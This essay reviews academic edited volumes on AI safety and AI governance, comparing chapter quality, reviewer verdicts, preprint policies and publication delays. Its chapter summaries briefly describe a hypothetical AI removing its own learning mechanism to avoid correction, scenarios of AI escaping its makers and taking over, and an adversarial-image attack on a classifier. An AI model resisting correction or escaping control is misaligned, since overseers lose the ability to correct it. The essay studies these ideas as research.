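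All of this is argument and anecdote, and nobody quoted here measured whether a good chapter loses readers or respect because of its neighbours. The claim that weak neighbours hurt a good chapter also partly conflicts with the complaint that nobody finds chapters. A reader who reaches one chapter through a search engine may never see the others, and a reader who leafs through the whole book and notices the weak chapters has at least found the strong one. The harm is most likely among people who judge the book as a whole, such as reviewers, librarians and hiring committees.

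### Posting a free version at once

A compromise between Bishop's advice and the defence of edited volumes is to write the chapter but put a free version online from the start. *How to bury your academic writing*, a post on the website of the scholarly communication group FORCE11, takes roughly this position. Its author, a biomedical researcher, says that chapters allow more speculation and literary freedom than articles, and counts some of their own chapters among their best work. But the author can now get most of them only as old word-processor files, and concludes that people should write such pieces online where others can read them.

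A commenter on Bishop's post would agree to write a chapter only if the publisher let authors post a preprint in their university's repository. Bishop liked this rule, though she noted that people might still not know the chapter existed. She had recently put one of her own chapters online, and it got 132 views in a day. As she said, views are not citations, but they do suggest that at least some of the readers the book hadn't reached were willing to look at the chapter.

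Whether an author can follow the rule depends on the publisher and on which version of the text goes online. Springer Nature is the most helpful of the main publishers. Its *Open access policies for books* let contributors to an edited volume post a preprint of their own chapter on arXiv or a personal website at any time. They must wait 12 months after publication to post the accepted manuscript, which includes changes made in review. The policy excludes what Springer calls major reference works, so anyone invited to write for a large handbook would need to ask whether it counts as one. Cambridge University Press's *Green Open Access policy for books* also lets authors make preprints public, under any licence.

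The rules for accepted manuscripts are stricter. Taylor & Francis' *Open access books FAQ*, which covers Routledge and CRC Press, sets a wait of 12 months for books in science and technology and 18 months for the humanities and social sciences. Oxford University Press' *Author reuse and self-archiving* lets handbook contributors share up to 25% of their chapter after 12 months, which is of little use to readers who want to follow the argument. Oxford's policy covers only versions from after publication, so contributors must agree with the editor on whether they can post an earlier draft. *Book Chapter Policies*, a list from the Swiss research library Lib4RI, shows waits at other publishers ranging from none at Emerald to 36 months at the Royal Society of Chemistry.

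For AI safety, a year's wait on top of the time it takes to produce the book is too long, so in practice the compromise means posting a preprint. This answers Bishop's objection about access and, if the preprint is on arXiv, much of Anderson's about discovery. It doesn't solve the problem of weak chapters elsewhere in the book, and readers may get a text that no reviewer has improved. Once the preprint has reached the people who were going to read it, the book can add only its editing, its review and whatever standing the publisher's name brings.

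Authors with money can avoid the wait by paying to make the final chapter free to read. In 2019 the British Academy found eight publishers with listed prices, which averaged just over £1,500 a chapter before tax. Few authors had paid. One difficulty, a publisher pointed out, is that editors invite the contributors to these books, which makes it awkward to charge them.

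## The 2018 volume on AI safety and security: its contents and their uneven quality

Yampolskiy's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* is the best volume for testing the complaint about uneven chapters. It is the only main volume that is mostly about AI safety, and several people reviewed it soon after it came out, two of them more or less chapter by chapter.

The book has 474 pages and 28 chapters, by 46 authors besides Yampolskiy. Part I, "Concerns of Luminaries", reprints 11 pieces from 2000 to 2017 in chronological order. It opens with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a *Wired* article by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, and closes with a paper by Bostrom on whether AI developers should share their work openly. Part II, "Responses of Scholars", has the 17 commissioned chapters. Routledge's table of contents lists them alphabetically by first author, so a chapter on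 protecting robots from hackers comes between one on addiction in a superintelligent AI and one on voting theory.

Not all of these 17 chapters were written strictly for the book. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016), a version of chapter 16, went online about two years before the book came out.

### The chapters by subject and kind

The table sorts the chapters by subject and by what they mainly contain. Formal chapters contain a theorem, a mathematical bound or a formal method. Experimental chapters report a test their authors ran, and surveys review existing results, methods or possibilities. All other chapters are classed as essays, a category that includes both Joy's magazine article and closely argued papers such as Omohundro's. An asterisk marks a reprint. Some chapters could fit more than one category.

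| Subject | Formal | Experiment | Survey | Essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and values of AI systems (10) | Loreggia and colleagues | | Soares\*, Prasad | Omohundro\*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky\*, Tegmark\*, Herd and colleagues, Miller, Umbrello and De Bellis, Walker |
| Controlling and checking powerful AI (5) | Häggström, Jilk | | | Drexler\*, Bekdash, Frenkel |
| Security of existing systems (3) | | Kurakin and colleagues\* | Kuznetsov and colleagues, Portugal and colleagues | |
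| Politics, conflict and routes to catastrophe (6) | | | Sotala | Chessen\*, Bostrom\*, Tinnirello, Torres, Turchin and Denkenberger |
| The future of technology in general (4) | | | | Joy\*, Kurzweil\*, Brin\*, Warwick |

Nineteen chapters are essays, five are surveys, three are formal and one reports an experiment. CRC Press promised a technical book, but perhaps a third of the chapters fit that description.

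Jilk has the clearest formal result, a proof that no general procedure can decide, for every agent, whether it will always follow a given set of rules. He models an agent as a policy that picks an action after each history of actions and observations, and the rules as the set of histories that count as good. The rules must forbid something, and they must always leave the agent a good action to take. The proof uses Rice's theorem, a standard result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given non-trivial property.

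Jilk calls this unsurprising. Someone could still prove that one particular agent is safe, for example an agent that never does anything. But they would need a new proof every time a developer changed the code, and the rules would cover only actions, while people care about consequences. Jilk concludes that researchers should stop using words like "guarantee" and "ensure" about the safety of general AI.

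### Four contrasting chapters

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, asks how a superintelligent system could learn what people value. A system told to cure cancer might kidnap test subjects, because nothing in its goal rules that out. The system would need both to understand what its makers meant and to have a reason to act on it. Soares doubts that programmers could fix this by adding prohibitions. He argues that if a machine were told to produce as many signs of human happiness as possible, as an old proposal suggested, it would build huge numbers of tiny, easily made puppets that look happy. The goal doesn't specify the puppets' size or moral worth, so the machine would push both to whatever extreme raised the count.

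His alternative is to train the system on labelled examples of good and bad outcomes, much as engineers train software to recognise cats. He then lists what could go wrong. A system that already liked the puppets might remove its own learning mechanism before anyone could correct it. A system trained to make diamond, defined in terms of carbon atoms, might switch to a model of physics based on protons, neutrons and electrons and no longer find any carbon in it. The training examples might also leave out something too obvious for people to mention, such as that happy-looking things should have brains. Soares doesn't solve these problems or claim to. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced the paper as the last of six describing the institute's research agenda, and a conference workshop accepted a revised version in 2016.

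*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports an experiment on existing technology. An adversarial example is an input, here an image, altered very slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Earlier attacks on neural networks fed the altered file directly to the network. To test whether altered images would still fool a classifier when seen through a camera, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the photos automatically and gave them to Inception, an image classifier.

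Their simplest method shifts every pixel value by the same small amount, in whichever direction would increase the classifier's error. With shifts of 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, the classifier's first guess was right for 79.8% of the clean photos but only 36.4% of the altered ones. Subtler methods fooled the classifier more often on the original files but less often on photos of the printouts. One cut accuracy to 1% on the files but only to 60% on the photos, probably because printing and photographing wiped out the finer changes. Each figure comes from about a hundred images, and the attackers had full knowledge of the classifier. In a separate demonstration, though, the printed images also fooled a phone app that ran a different model.

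Kaj Sotala's chapter catalogues ways that AI could cause a catastrophe. Sotala (2018) complains in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, a summary for his website, that most discussions follow one story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes its makers and takes over the world. Critics can fairly object that such a story depends on many details all coming true. Sotala replies that the risk is disjunctive, meaning that several different things could happen and any one of them would be bad enough.

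Sotala argues that an AI might need only one dangerous skill, such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people. It might not have to escape, because its owners could release it to make money, for ethical reasons or because they trusted it. Sotala also lowers the threshold for concern. Bostrom wrote about a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world completely. Sotala adds a "major strategic advantage", enough to pose a catastrophic risk, which he defines as one that could kill at least ten million people. In one of his scenarios, many fairly weak AIs attack early because each expects a stronger rival to appear soon. His summary gives no probabilities. Listing more routes to disaster raises the total risk only as far as those routes are plausible, so the list is a starting point for an estimate.

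Edward Frenkel's *AI Safety* (2018) is seven pages long, including references, compared with 24 for Sotala's chapter. Frenkel, a mathematician at Berkeley, begins by saying he is not an expert in AI safety. He argues that a safety system is only as reliable as the people who run it, and gives the example of the Germanwings copilot who hid his suicidal tendencies from the airline and crashed a plane in 2015 with 149 other people on board. Someone in charge of AI safety might similarly believe that robots should replace humans, and sabotage the work.

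Most of the chapter is about Frenkel's own life. In 1984, when he was 16, examiners at Moscow State University failed him because of his Jewish surname, and he writes that it took him 30 years to face what this had done to him. He wants computer science degrees to include psychology courses on trauma. The worry about sabotage is reasonable, but Frenkel gives no evidence that such courses would reduce it, and they seem unlikely to deter a committed saboteur.

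A reviewer could rerun the printing experiment or look for a way around one of Soares's problems, but it is much harder to say what would make Frenkel's chapter right or wrong. This difference alone makes it difficult to grade all 28 chapters on one scale.

### What two readers thought of each chapter

Michaël Trazzi and Peter McCluskey reviewed the book in 2018. Trazzi read it to get a comprehensive view of the field and commented on every chapter. McCluskey, writing in December, discussed 16 chapters, ordered roughly by how much they seemed to matter for the largest risks from AI. He left out the other 12, saying he had "ignored some of the less important papers".

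Neither reviewer gave marks, so the labels in the table are an interpretation of their comments. "Off subject" means the reviewer thought the chapter didn't belong in a book on AI safety or wasn't really about AI. "Weak" means the comments were mainly critical for some other reason. The first 11 rows are the reprints.

| Chapter | Trazzi | McCluskey |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Joy | Mixed: enjoyable, but not much about AI | Not discussed |
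| 2. Kurzweil | Good: knows the risks better than expected | Not discussed |
| 3. Omohundro | Good: essential | Good: a classic, if a bit too ready to see AI as human |
| 4. Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Good: ties the book together | Good: succinct |
| 5. Tegmark | Good: exciting points | Mixed: a slightly different angle, with an unlikely example |
| 6. Drexler | Mixed: hard to follow, interesting conclusion | Good: probably the most important, though cryptic |
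| 7. Soares | Good: clear and direct | Good: placed near the top, no criticism |
| 8. Kurakin and colleagues | Good: concrete experiments | Not discussed |
| 9. Brin | Weak: fuzzy | Not discussed |
| 10. Chessen | Mixed: insightful, but too short-term | Mixed: a real worry, with uninspired policy advice |
| 11. Bostrom | Good: dense but fundamental | Good: thoughtful |
| 12. Bekdash | Good: concrete and ambitious | Weak: assumes implausibly humanlike AI |
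| 13. Frenkel | Off subject: a touching story | Not discussed |
| 14. Häggström | Good: very clear, despite some doubts | Weak: unrealistic |
| 15. Herd and colleagues | Mixed: clear but a bit redundant | Mixed: vaguely plausible concerns |
| 16. Jilk | Weak: too technical for non-experts | Not discussed |
| 17. Kuznetsov and colleagues | Good: very well presented | Not discussed |
| 18. Loreggia and colleagues | Weak: hard to follow | Not discussed |
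| 19. Miller | Good: clear and convincing | Weak: matters only on bizarre assumptions |
| 20. Portugal and colleagues | Good: shows why robot security matters | Off subject: routine security |
| 21. Prasad | Off subject: more ethics than safety | Off subject: out of place |
| 22. Sotala | Good: a useful diagram | Mixed: somewhat useful |
| 23. Tinnirello | Off subject: true of any very destructive weapon | Not discussed |
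| 24. Torres | Good: clear diagrams | Weak: wrong about important details |
| 25. Turchin and Denkenberger | Good: made the case for studying military AI | Mixed: good reminders, sloppy writing |
| 26. Umbrello and De Bellis | Weak: too abstract | Not discussed |
| 27. Walker | Off subject: and superficial on ethics | Not discussed |
| 28. Warwick | Weak: out-of-date questions | Not discussed |

Trazzi thought four of the 17 commissioned chapters were off the subject and another four were weak. McCluskey discussed only nine of the chapters, and thought two were off the subject and four were weak. Another reader of the same reviews might classify a chapter or two differently.

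Mahendra Prasad's chapter is the only one that both reviewers openly rejected. It applies social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, to the question of whose values an AI should follow. McCluskey expected a superintelligent AI to have much better evidence of what people want than their votes. Trazzi suspected that Prasad had adapted the chapter from an article on AI ethics.

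They disagreed outright about five chapters: those by Bekdash, Häggström (on whether people could safely use an untrustworthy AI that only answers questions), Miller, Torres, and Portugal and colleagues. The last describes security holes in a popular operating system for robots. Trazzi thought it was relevant because a safe AI is no use if someone can hack the robot it runs on, while McCluskey saw an ordinary security problem with little bearing on human-level AI.

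Gus Bekdash offers 22 principles for AI, modelled on the ways people keep one another in check. Trazzi liked how specific they were. McCluskey thought the proposal that AIs should die and go to an artificial heaven could matter only for AI that was implausibly like a person, and he was unsettled by Bekdash's confidence that a global law could enforce the rules. Andro Pavuna, who reviewed the book for the Croatian journal *Međunarodne studije*, called the principles a valuable contribution but of limited use at AI's level of development at the time.

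Trazzi and McCluskey disagree more seriously about Phil Torres's chapter, which argues that only a friendly superintelligence ruling the world could stop malicious people from destroying it with new weapons. Trazzi praised the diagrams and took the idea more seriously after reading the chapter. McCluskey found what looks like a mistake in the reasoning, which treats each person's chance of getting such a weapon as independent of everyone else's. If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance, there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If they all face the same obstacle, such as one missing piece of technology, that chance could be as low as 0.1%. This objection should count for more than a reader's general impression because other people can check it.

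The two reviewers may have agreed more than the table suggests. McCluskey skipped eight commissioned chapters, and Trazzi had criticised seven of them. If McCluskey had skipped eight at random, we would expect Trazzi to have criticised about four of them, and the chance of seven or more would be well under 1%. So McCluskey's omissions probably reflect, to some degree, what he thought of the chapters. Counting every skipped chapter as a poor verdict would raise his total of poor verdicts from six to 14 of the 17, which is surely too many. It would include, for example, the chapter by Kuznetsov and colleagues on adversarial attacks, which Trazzi thought very well presented and McCluskey may have skipped only because it concerns current systems.

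Even so, two readers' opinions can't settle how good the chapters are, or distinguish a bad chapter from one that happened to annoy one reader. They also judged different things, since Trazzi mostly cared whether a newcomer could follow a chapter and McCluskey whether it mattered for the largest risks. Trazzi thought the symbols in Jilk's chapter were unnecessary, but Jilk's proof depends on them. A better test would be to have several specialists in each chapter's subject rate its relevance, correctness and clarity separately, without knowing who wrote it.

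Their one clear agreement also looks less secure now. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, presented at a leading machine learning conference, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should use social choice theory when the people whose feedback trains an AI system disagree. They noted that little work had yet connected computational social choice with the alignment of modern AI. A workshop on the subject had met in Berkeley the previous December. Prasad was therefore early to a real research topic, and it was wrong to call the subject "out of place". That doesn't make the 2018 chapter good, and McCluskey's doubt about superintelligent AI may still be right, because Conitzer and colleagues were writing about today's systems.

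Häggström (2018), in *An essential collection on AI safety and security*, wrote that the book's quality was "admittedly uneven", while predicting that the book would soon be essential reading. His admission is stronger evidence of unevenness because he was a contributor and disclosed a vested interest. He also said he hadn't yet read every chapter in detail, and recommended Trazzi's review because Trazzi had. He named the new chapters by Miller, Sotala and Torres as among the most interesting. All three had discussed their chapters in detail at a research programme he co-organised in Gothenburg in autumn 2017. McCluskey thought two of those three chapters weak, so people who agree that the book is uneven don't necessarily agree on which chapters are weak.

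### Whether the chapters belong together

A May 2019 review in *International Affairs*, which Routledge quotes, calls the contributions "well integrated" and says "the chapters speak to each other". McCluskey saw few signs that many of the contributors knew what the others had written. He found a modest cluster who broadly agreed with Bostrom, but thought half the papers showed about as much consensus on their topic as you would get from "asking medieval peasants about airplane safety".

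The reference lists of four chapters give a rough check on whether the chapters cite one another. Kurakin and colleagues cite no other chapter, and neither does Soares in the 2015 version of his, though he cites other work by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Sotala. Both papers predate the book, so they could have cited only reprinted chapters that had already been published. Frenkel wrote his chapter for the book, and none of his 21 references is to another chapter. Jilk cites one, the physicist Max Tegmark's paper on friendly AI, as evidence that people would find it extremely hard to agree on which outcomes are good.

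Another link appears in the abstract of *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, by Turchin and Denkenberger. The paper builds on the work Omohundro began on the drives an advanced AI would have whatever its goals, such as protecting itself. It adds a drive to militarise, because an AI would need to defeat its rivals or bargain with them. Here a Part II chapter does respond to a Part I chapter, as the headings indicate.

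In both links, a commissioned chapter cites a well-known older paper, and Jilk had made his citation in 2016, before the book existed. No commissioned chapter cites another in any of the four lists. Pavuna also found the chapters in Part II unconnected, though he put this kindly, saying that readers could choose what interested them. He noted that most of the rest of the book contradicts Torres's hope for a friendly superintelligence in charge. An editor could have asked another contributor to reply to Torres, as the editors of *Singularity Hypotheses* did with their contributors.

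Part I holds together better. Kurzweil was answering Joy, and Trazzi was pleased to find Bostrom and Yudkowsky answering Kurzweil and citing Omohundro. Judging from this small sample, *International Affairs* has a point about the reprints, and McCluskey is mostly right about the new chapters. The reprints were already responding to one another before Yampolskiy collected them, but he also made some connections himself. In a footnote, Frenkel credits him with noticing a similarity between the unconscious mind and the hidden layers of a neural network, whose workings are also hard to explain.

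### Why the quality varies

One likely cause of the unevenness is that the book mixes reprints with new work. Yampolskiy could choose the reprints from nearly two decades of writing, and other people had already found many of them worth reading. Most of the new chapters had not been tested in this way. The reviewers' verdicts fit this explanation. Trazzi called only one of the 11 reprints weak, but he found eight of the 17 new chapters weak or off the subject. McCluskey was as severe about six of the nine new chapters he discussed, but about none of the seven reprints. Reputation may account for part of the gap, since both reviewers knew that Omohundro's paper was a classic.

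Yampolskiy also seems to have invited people from an unusually wide range of fields. Frenkel accepted because the subject interested him and he wanted to raise something he thought others ignored. Pavuna admired the range of fields and called it a bold way to present AI as an interdisciplinary subject, but he couldn't tell which disciplines belonged. Narrower invitations would probably have excluded Frenkel's memoir, and might well have excluded Prasad's chapter, which appeared six years before Conitzer and colleagues made a similar case.

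Both of these stem from the lack of a shared definition of the problem. Jilk noticed that Yudkowsky wrote of "friendly" AI, Bostrom of "safe" AI, and Stuart Russell and colleagues of "beneficial" AI, each with slightly different connotations. According to Pavuna, few of the contributors discussed how near superintelligence was, and those who did gave dates from 2020 to several centuries away. Contributors whose estimates differ that much are hardly working on the same problem. A further difficulty is that the title covers both safety and security. Portugal and colleagues' chapter on robots clearly fits "security", even if McCluskey was right that it has little to do with superintelligence. The boundary between the two terms was still unclear enough in 2025 to be the subject of a paper, *AI Safety vs. AI Security*.

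A better definition would mainly have helped with the chapters that reviewers thought were off topic. It wouldn't have made the chapter by Loreggia and colleagues easier to follow. Trazzi complained that the chapter explains very little about how its method works, and that he didn't know the formal notation for preferences it relies on. An editor could have fixed that by asking for another page or two.

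## The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance: its contents, its reviews and its delay

The seven editors of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* divided its nine sections among themselves, whereas Yampolskiy edited his book alone. Justin Bullock edited the introduction and the section on international politics, and Johannes Himmelreich edited the sections on ethics and domestic policy. Yu-Che Chen and Matthew Young together edited two sections, one on frameworks for governing AI and one on putting them into practice. Valerie Hudson edited the section on regulation, Baobao Zhang the one on the views of workers and the public, and Anton Korinek the one on economics. Hudson was not an obvious match for her section, since she holds a chair in international affairs.

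Oxford University Press gives the handbook's length as 1,096 pages, or about 22 a chapter. The book is a good test of the complaint about delay, because some of its authors put dated drafts online and because both AI and the law changed a great deal before it was printed.

### What the 49 chapters cover

The table lists each chapter under one main subject, based mostly on its title and its place in the book. Several chapters could go in two rows.

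| Main subject | Chapters | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Public administration and domestic policy | 11 | Social security rulings, smart cities, health care |
| Law, regulation and auditing | 9 | Permits for AI systems, AI audits |
| Ethics and political philosophy | 7 | Fairness, privacy, power |
| International politics | 7 | US–China relations, NATO, the EU |
| Advanced AI and large-scale risk | 6 | Alignment, system safety |
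| Economics | 5 | Unemployment, shared prosperity |
| The public, workers and organisations | 4 | Public opinion, workers' role in AI ethics |

About two thirds of the chapters (32) are on public administration, law, international politics or economics. At most six are on advanced AI or very large risks, and only three of those have titles that point to AI safety. In one, Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish between getting an AI system to do what its operator wants and getting it to serve society as a whole. In another, Roel Dobbe draws on system safety, an engineering approach to preventing accidents in complex systems. The third, Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022), is about how developers can let people use powerful AI models without giving them copies.

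The other three are Dafoe's overview, Ben Garfinkel's historical perspective on the impact of AI, and a survey by Jess Whittlestone and Sam Clarke (2022), *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*. Garfinkel's is the most doubtful of the six. Whittlestone and Clarke write that AI governance should reduce the risk of serious harm while keeping the benefits of innovation. This requires predicting effects that are often indirect and spread over many people, and deciding what a good use of AI would be. They don't think agreement on broad principles is enough to decide what counts as a good use. Nearly everyone wants AI systems to protect privacy, for example, but most people would presumably give up some privacy for life-saving medical treatments. Much of this applies equally to a hospital's software and to a system that might cause a catastrophe, so any line between chapters on risk and chapters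 on ordinary policy is partly artificial.

Four of the six are the first four chapters of the book. Someone who starts at the front therefore meets the largest risks straight away, but has 17 more chapters to read before Dobbe's and another eight before Shevlane's. Five of the six have at least one author from Oxford, Cambridge or the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began at Bostrom's institute. Like the early books on AI safety, the handbook drew mostly on a small circle of writers for this subject.

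### Who wrote them

*The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, Table of Contents*, a pre-publication list, names 80 chapter authors and gives their positions. By main position, 68 worked or studied at universities, five worked for companies (one of them a law firm), four for non-profits or think tanks, and three for public bodies. Three of the 12 people outside universities also had a university position, and counting them would bring the university total to 71.

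Only two authors, Dafoe at DeepMind and Jack Clark at Anthropic, worked for companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Few of the others had an employer with much to lose from regulation, which is an advantage, but nearly everyone was writing about those companies from outside.

The contributors ranged in seniority from eight doctoral students, including Shevlane, to Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2024. All seven editors wrote or co-wrote a chapter, six of them for a section they oversaw. Editors can hardly review their own work impartially, but another editor could always have reviewed these chapters.

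Oxford University Press advertises "a global perspective", which is a stretch. Going by the first institution listed for each of the 80 authors, six worked outside the United States and Europe: two in Mexico and one each in Australia, Canada, Singapore and Taiwan. None gave an institution in mainland China, India or Africa. Affiliations don't show where authors grew up, and the publisher also meant cultural backgrounds. Still, the chapter on the role of the Global South is by Marie-Therese Png of the Oxford Internet Institute.

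### What the reviewers thought

Kevin Macnish reviewed the handbook for *Computer Law & Security Review*. In the passage that Oxford University Press quotes, he calls it "a fair starting point" for learning how different disciplines see the problem, and recommends it to undergraduates and to academics new to the field. He thinks many chapters are clear, well written and useful for finding further research.

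This is decent support for the claim that a handbook helps newcomers find their way around the field, but much weaker evidence about how consistent the chapters are in quality. "Many of the chapters" allows for some that are less good, but publishers select praise, so the wording isn't much evidence either way. Oxford also quotes Thomas Schürmann of Delphi Nexus Stack, who calls the book a must-read and highlights its content on ethics, regulation, economics and security policy. His list doesn't include AI safety, which fits the chapter count.

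Vahid Nick Pay's *AI governance* (2025) reviews the book in three pages of the journal *AI & Society*, or about a sixteenth of a page per chapter. Trazzi commented on all 28 chapters of Yampolskiy's book. Reviewers are less likely to check a larger volume chapter by chapter, so a big handbook may seem more even than a small one because nobody has looked as closely. Law Gazette's *At the beginning of a revolution* reviews a different collection, with more than 30 essays on AI and human rights over 570 pages. The reviewer had room to cover only some interesting themes, and judged the scholarship "commendable, though uneven in places".

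All 49 titles in the contents list are recognisably about governing AI or about its effects on society, and none looks like Frenkel's memoir. Dividing the subject into sections with their own editors probably helped to keep out chapters that didn't belong. Specialists in each subject would have to judge whether the chapters are equally accurate or clear.

The review also shows how slow academic publishing can be. The PhilPapers index added *AI governance* (2024) as a forthcoming review on 22 June 2024, about two months after the American hardback came out. The journal's printed issue is from 2025, at least six months after that listing.

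### From first drafts to print

Most of the timetable comes from library records and preprints. Princeton's cataloguers classed Oxford University Press's early online version as a database with monthly updates, a reasonable label because chapters were being added one at a time.

| Date | The handbook | AI and the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | | The European Commission proposes the Act |
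| 13 January 2022 | Shevlane posts a preprint | |
| By 10 February 2022 | The first chapter is online | |
| June 2022 | Whittlestone and Clarke post a preprint | |
| November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 16 October 2023 | A German library network opens a record for the printed book | |
| April 2024 | E-book and American hardback | The EU adopts the Act that spring |
| 17 October 2024 | European hardback | |
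| 31 October 2025 | Indian printing | |
| July 2026 | | An amendment to the Act takes effect |

More than two years passed between the first online chapter and the first printed copy. One trade listing dates the Oxford University Press hardback to April 2024 and the German bookseller's listing dates it to October, so European buyers waited another six months. *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* was quicker, taking about two years from the first invitations to authors to the finished book.

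Oxford hasn't explained the delay. The most likely cause is the number of people involved, because a printed book can't appear until its last chapter is ready, and with 80 authors a few will almost certainly be late. Printing and typesetting account for only part of the wait. The German record for the printed book dates from October 2023, when publication was already planned, and the American hardback followed about six months later. The roughly 20 months between the first chapter going online and that record were probably spent writing, reviewing and waiting for the other chapters.

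Online-first publication has also led to conflicting dates in references to the book. One online bibliography dates the chapter on the EU to 2022. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, dates Korinek and Megan Juelfs's chapter on the future of work to April 2023. Library catalogues date the whole book to 2024. Readers who want to work out what an author could have known at the time of writing therefore need to look for clues in the text rather than rely on the year in the reference.

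### "Structured access" before the book

Shevlane posted a first version of the chapter on arXiv on 13 January 2022 and a revised one on 11 April. The chapter addresses what a company should do with a powerful model that has both good and harmful uses. Letting anyone download the model helps outside researchers, but the company then cannot see how people use it or stop them. If the company keeps the model private, nobody outside can check whether it is safe, and its benefits go to waste.

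Structured access is a compromise between the two. The model stays on the developer's computers and people send it requests over the internet. They never get a copy, so they can't easily take it apart or remove its restrictions. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary for GovAI's website, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as the main example. OpenAI prohibited certain uses, such as targeted political advertising, and could monitor customers' use and cut off anyone who broke the rules. Researchers could still test the model, and had already studied its biases and how truthful its answers were.

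Until then, the debate had mostly been about "publication norms", meaning which papers, code and models researchers should release. Shevlane thought that controlling information had limits. Software is information that people can copy, but it is also a tool that they can use remotely, and a developer can control the use of a tool much more finely. The developer can also change its decision later, which Shevlane connects with the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are clear, it is too late to reverse them. If a model running on a company's own computers turns out to do serious harm, the company can withdraw or restrict it, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

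The obvious weakness is that the developer both makes the rules and decides who gets access. Shevlane suggests handing some of those decisions to a neutral third party, and thinks governments could eventually ban certain uses or require companies to let outsiders study widely used models. Researchers also need to see more than a model's answers. They might send their code to the company and get back only the results, or study saved copies of the model from earlier in its training. Shevlane leaves to further research the question of how much of a model's inner workings a company can show without making the model easy to steal.

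The idea of structured access spread well before the book was printed. On 19 June 2022 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published *Structured access to AI capabilities* (2022), a summary by Max Krueger, a consultant at Accenture. In January 2024, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), a paper on how academics have fallen behind companies in computing power, recommended structured access as a way for university researchers to study industry's models. It also warned that companies could worsen existing inequalities among researchers by choosing which ones to admit, and it called for standard procedures. It cited "Shevlane 2022". The first printed copies of the book came out in April 2024, 27 months after the preprint. By then ChatGPT, which people also use over the internet without getting a copy of the model, had been available for well over a year.

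Print publication gave Shevlane's chapter fixed page numbers, an index and a place on library shelves. It also put the chapter in the same book as Deborah Raji's on AI audits, and Shevlane had described external audits as a natural complement to structured access. But the two chapters are in different sections. Shevlane's is in "AI Governance from the Ground Up", which the editors meant for the views of the public, affected communities and activists within the tech industry. That is an odd place for a chapter on how developers can control access to their own models, and a reader looking under regulation could easily miss it.

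The handbook may have mattered more at the beginning. Shevlane calls the text a "chapter" in the preprint's abstract, so it was meant for the book from early on, and the editors' interest may be part of the reason it exists. Comparing only the preprint with the printed version would miss that benefit. But Shevlane was a doctoral student working on related questions and might well have written it as an article anyway.

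### A chapter on a law that kept changing

Charlotte Stix's *The ghost of AI governance past, present and future* (2022) covers AI policy in the European Union, which changed more than most of the handbook's subjects. According to an AI-generated abstract, the chapter starts with early steps such as the European Parliament's proposals on civil law rules for robotics, then covers policies in force or under discussion at the time, including the Commission's AI strategy and proposed AI Act, and finally looks ahead to large AI projects, EU agencies for AI, and technical standards. Stix argues that the EU became the global leader in regulating AI by adopting the idea of "trustworthy AI" early and building its later policies around it.

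When Stix wrote this, the Act was only a proposal. The Commission had published it on 21 April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states still had to consider it, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted at the time. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many different tasks. Lawmakers wrote those rules later, so Stix doesn't cover them.

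They wrote them over the next three years. The EU formally adopted the Act in spring 2024 (Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, *The European Union's AI Act*), so the American hardback, with its chapter on the proposed law, came out in the same season as the final one. The final version covers general-purpose models. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, saw this as a significant move from reacting to technology towards anticipating it, but doubted whether regulators could enforce the rules and whether the rules would last. The duty on each country to name an authority for enforcing the Act moved from Article 59 of the proposal to Article 70 of the law.

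The wider situation that Stix described has also changed. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the EU had begun to turn from being a regulatory power towards promoting innovation, partly because critics thought its rules were deterring investors and skilled workers. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July. The amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI apps that make fake nude images of people.

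A student who relied on the printed chapter for current law would therefore be wrong on several points, including whether the Act has been adopted. The Indian printing of October 2025 wouldn't help, because Oxford University Press lists the same 49 chapters for it. The first part of Stix's chapter has dated much less. The Parliament's recommendations on robots haven't changed, and readers can still learn there why the EU proposed such a law. Parts of the outlook were also sound. For example, the Commission set up an AI Office in 2024, which is close to what Stix had in mind.

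Journals could publish much faster. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) posted *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* as a preprint on 8 July 2021, less than three months after the Commission's proposal, and a law journal published it the same year. They wanted lawmakers to use the legislative process to fix the problems they had found, and a book printed in 2024 would have been too late. They updated the preprint in November 2021 and June 2022. Another piece by Stix, *Foundations for the future* (2021), on what new AI governance institutions should look like, came out in a journal on 29 September 2021, about two and a half years before the handbook was in print.

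The handbook compares better if the online version counts. A chapter available in 2022 was still in time for people following the negotiations, if they knew about it and could get access. Most of the delay applies to the printed book, so it matters less in subjects where hardly anyone waits for print.

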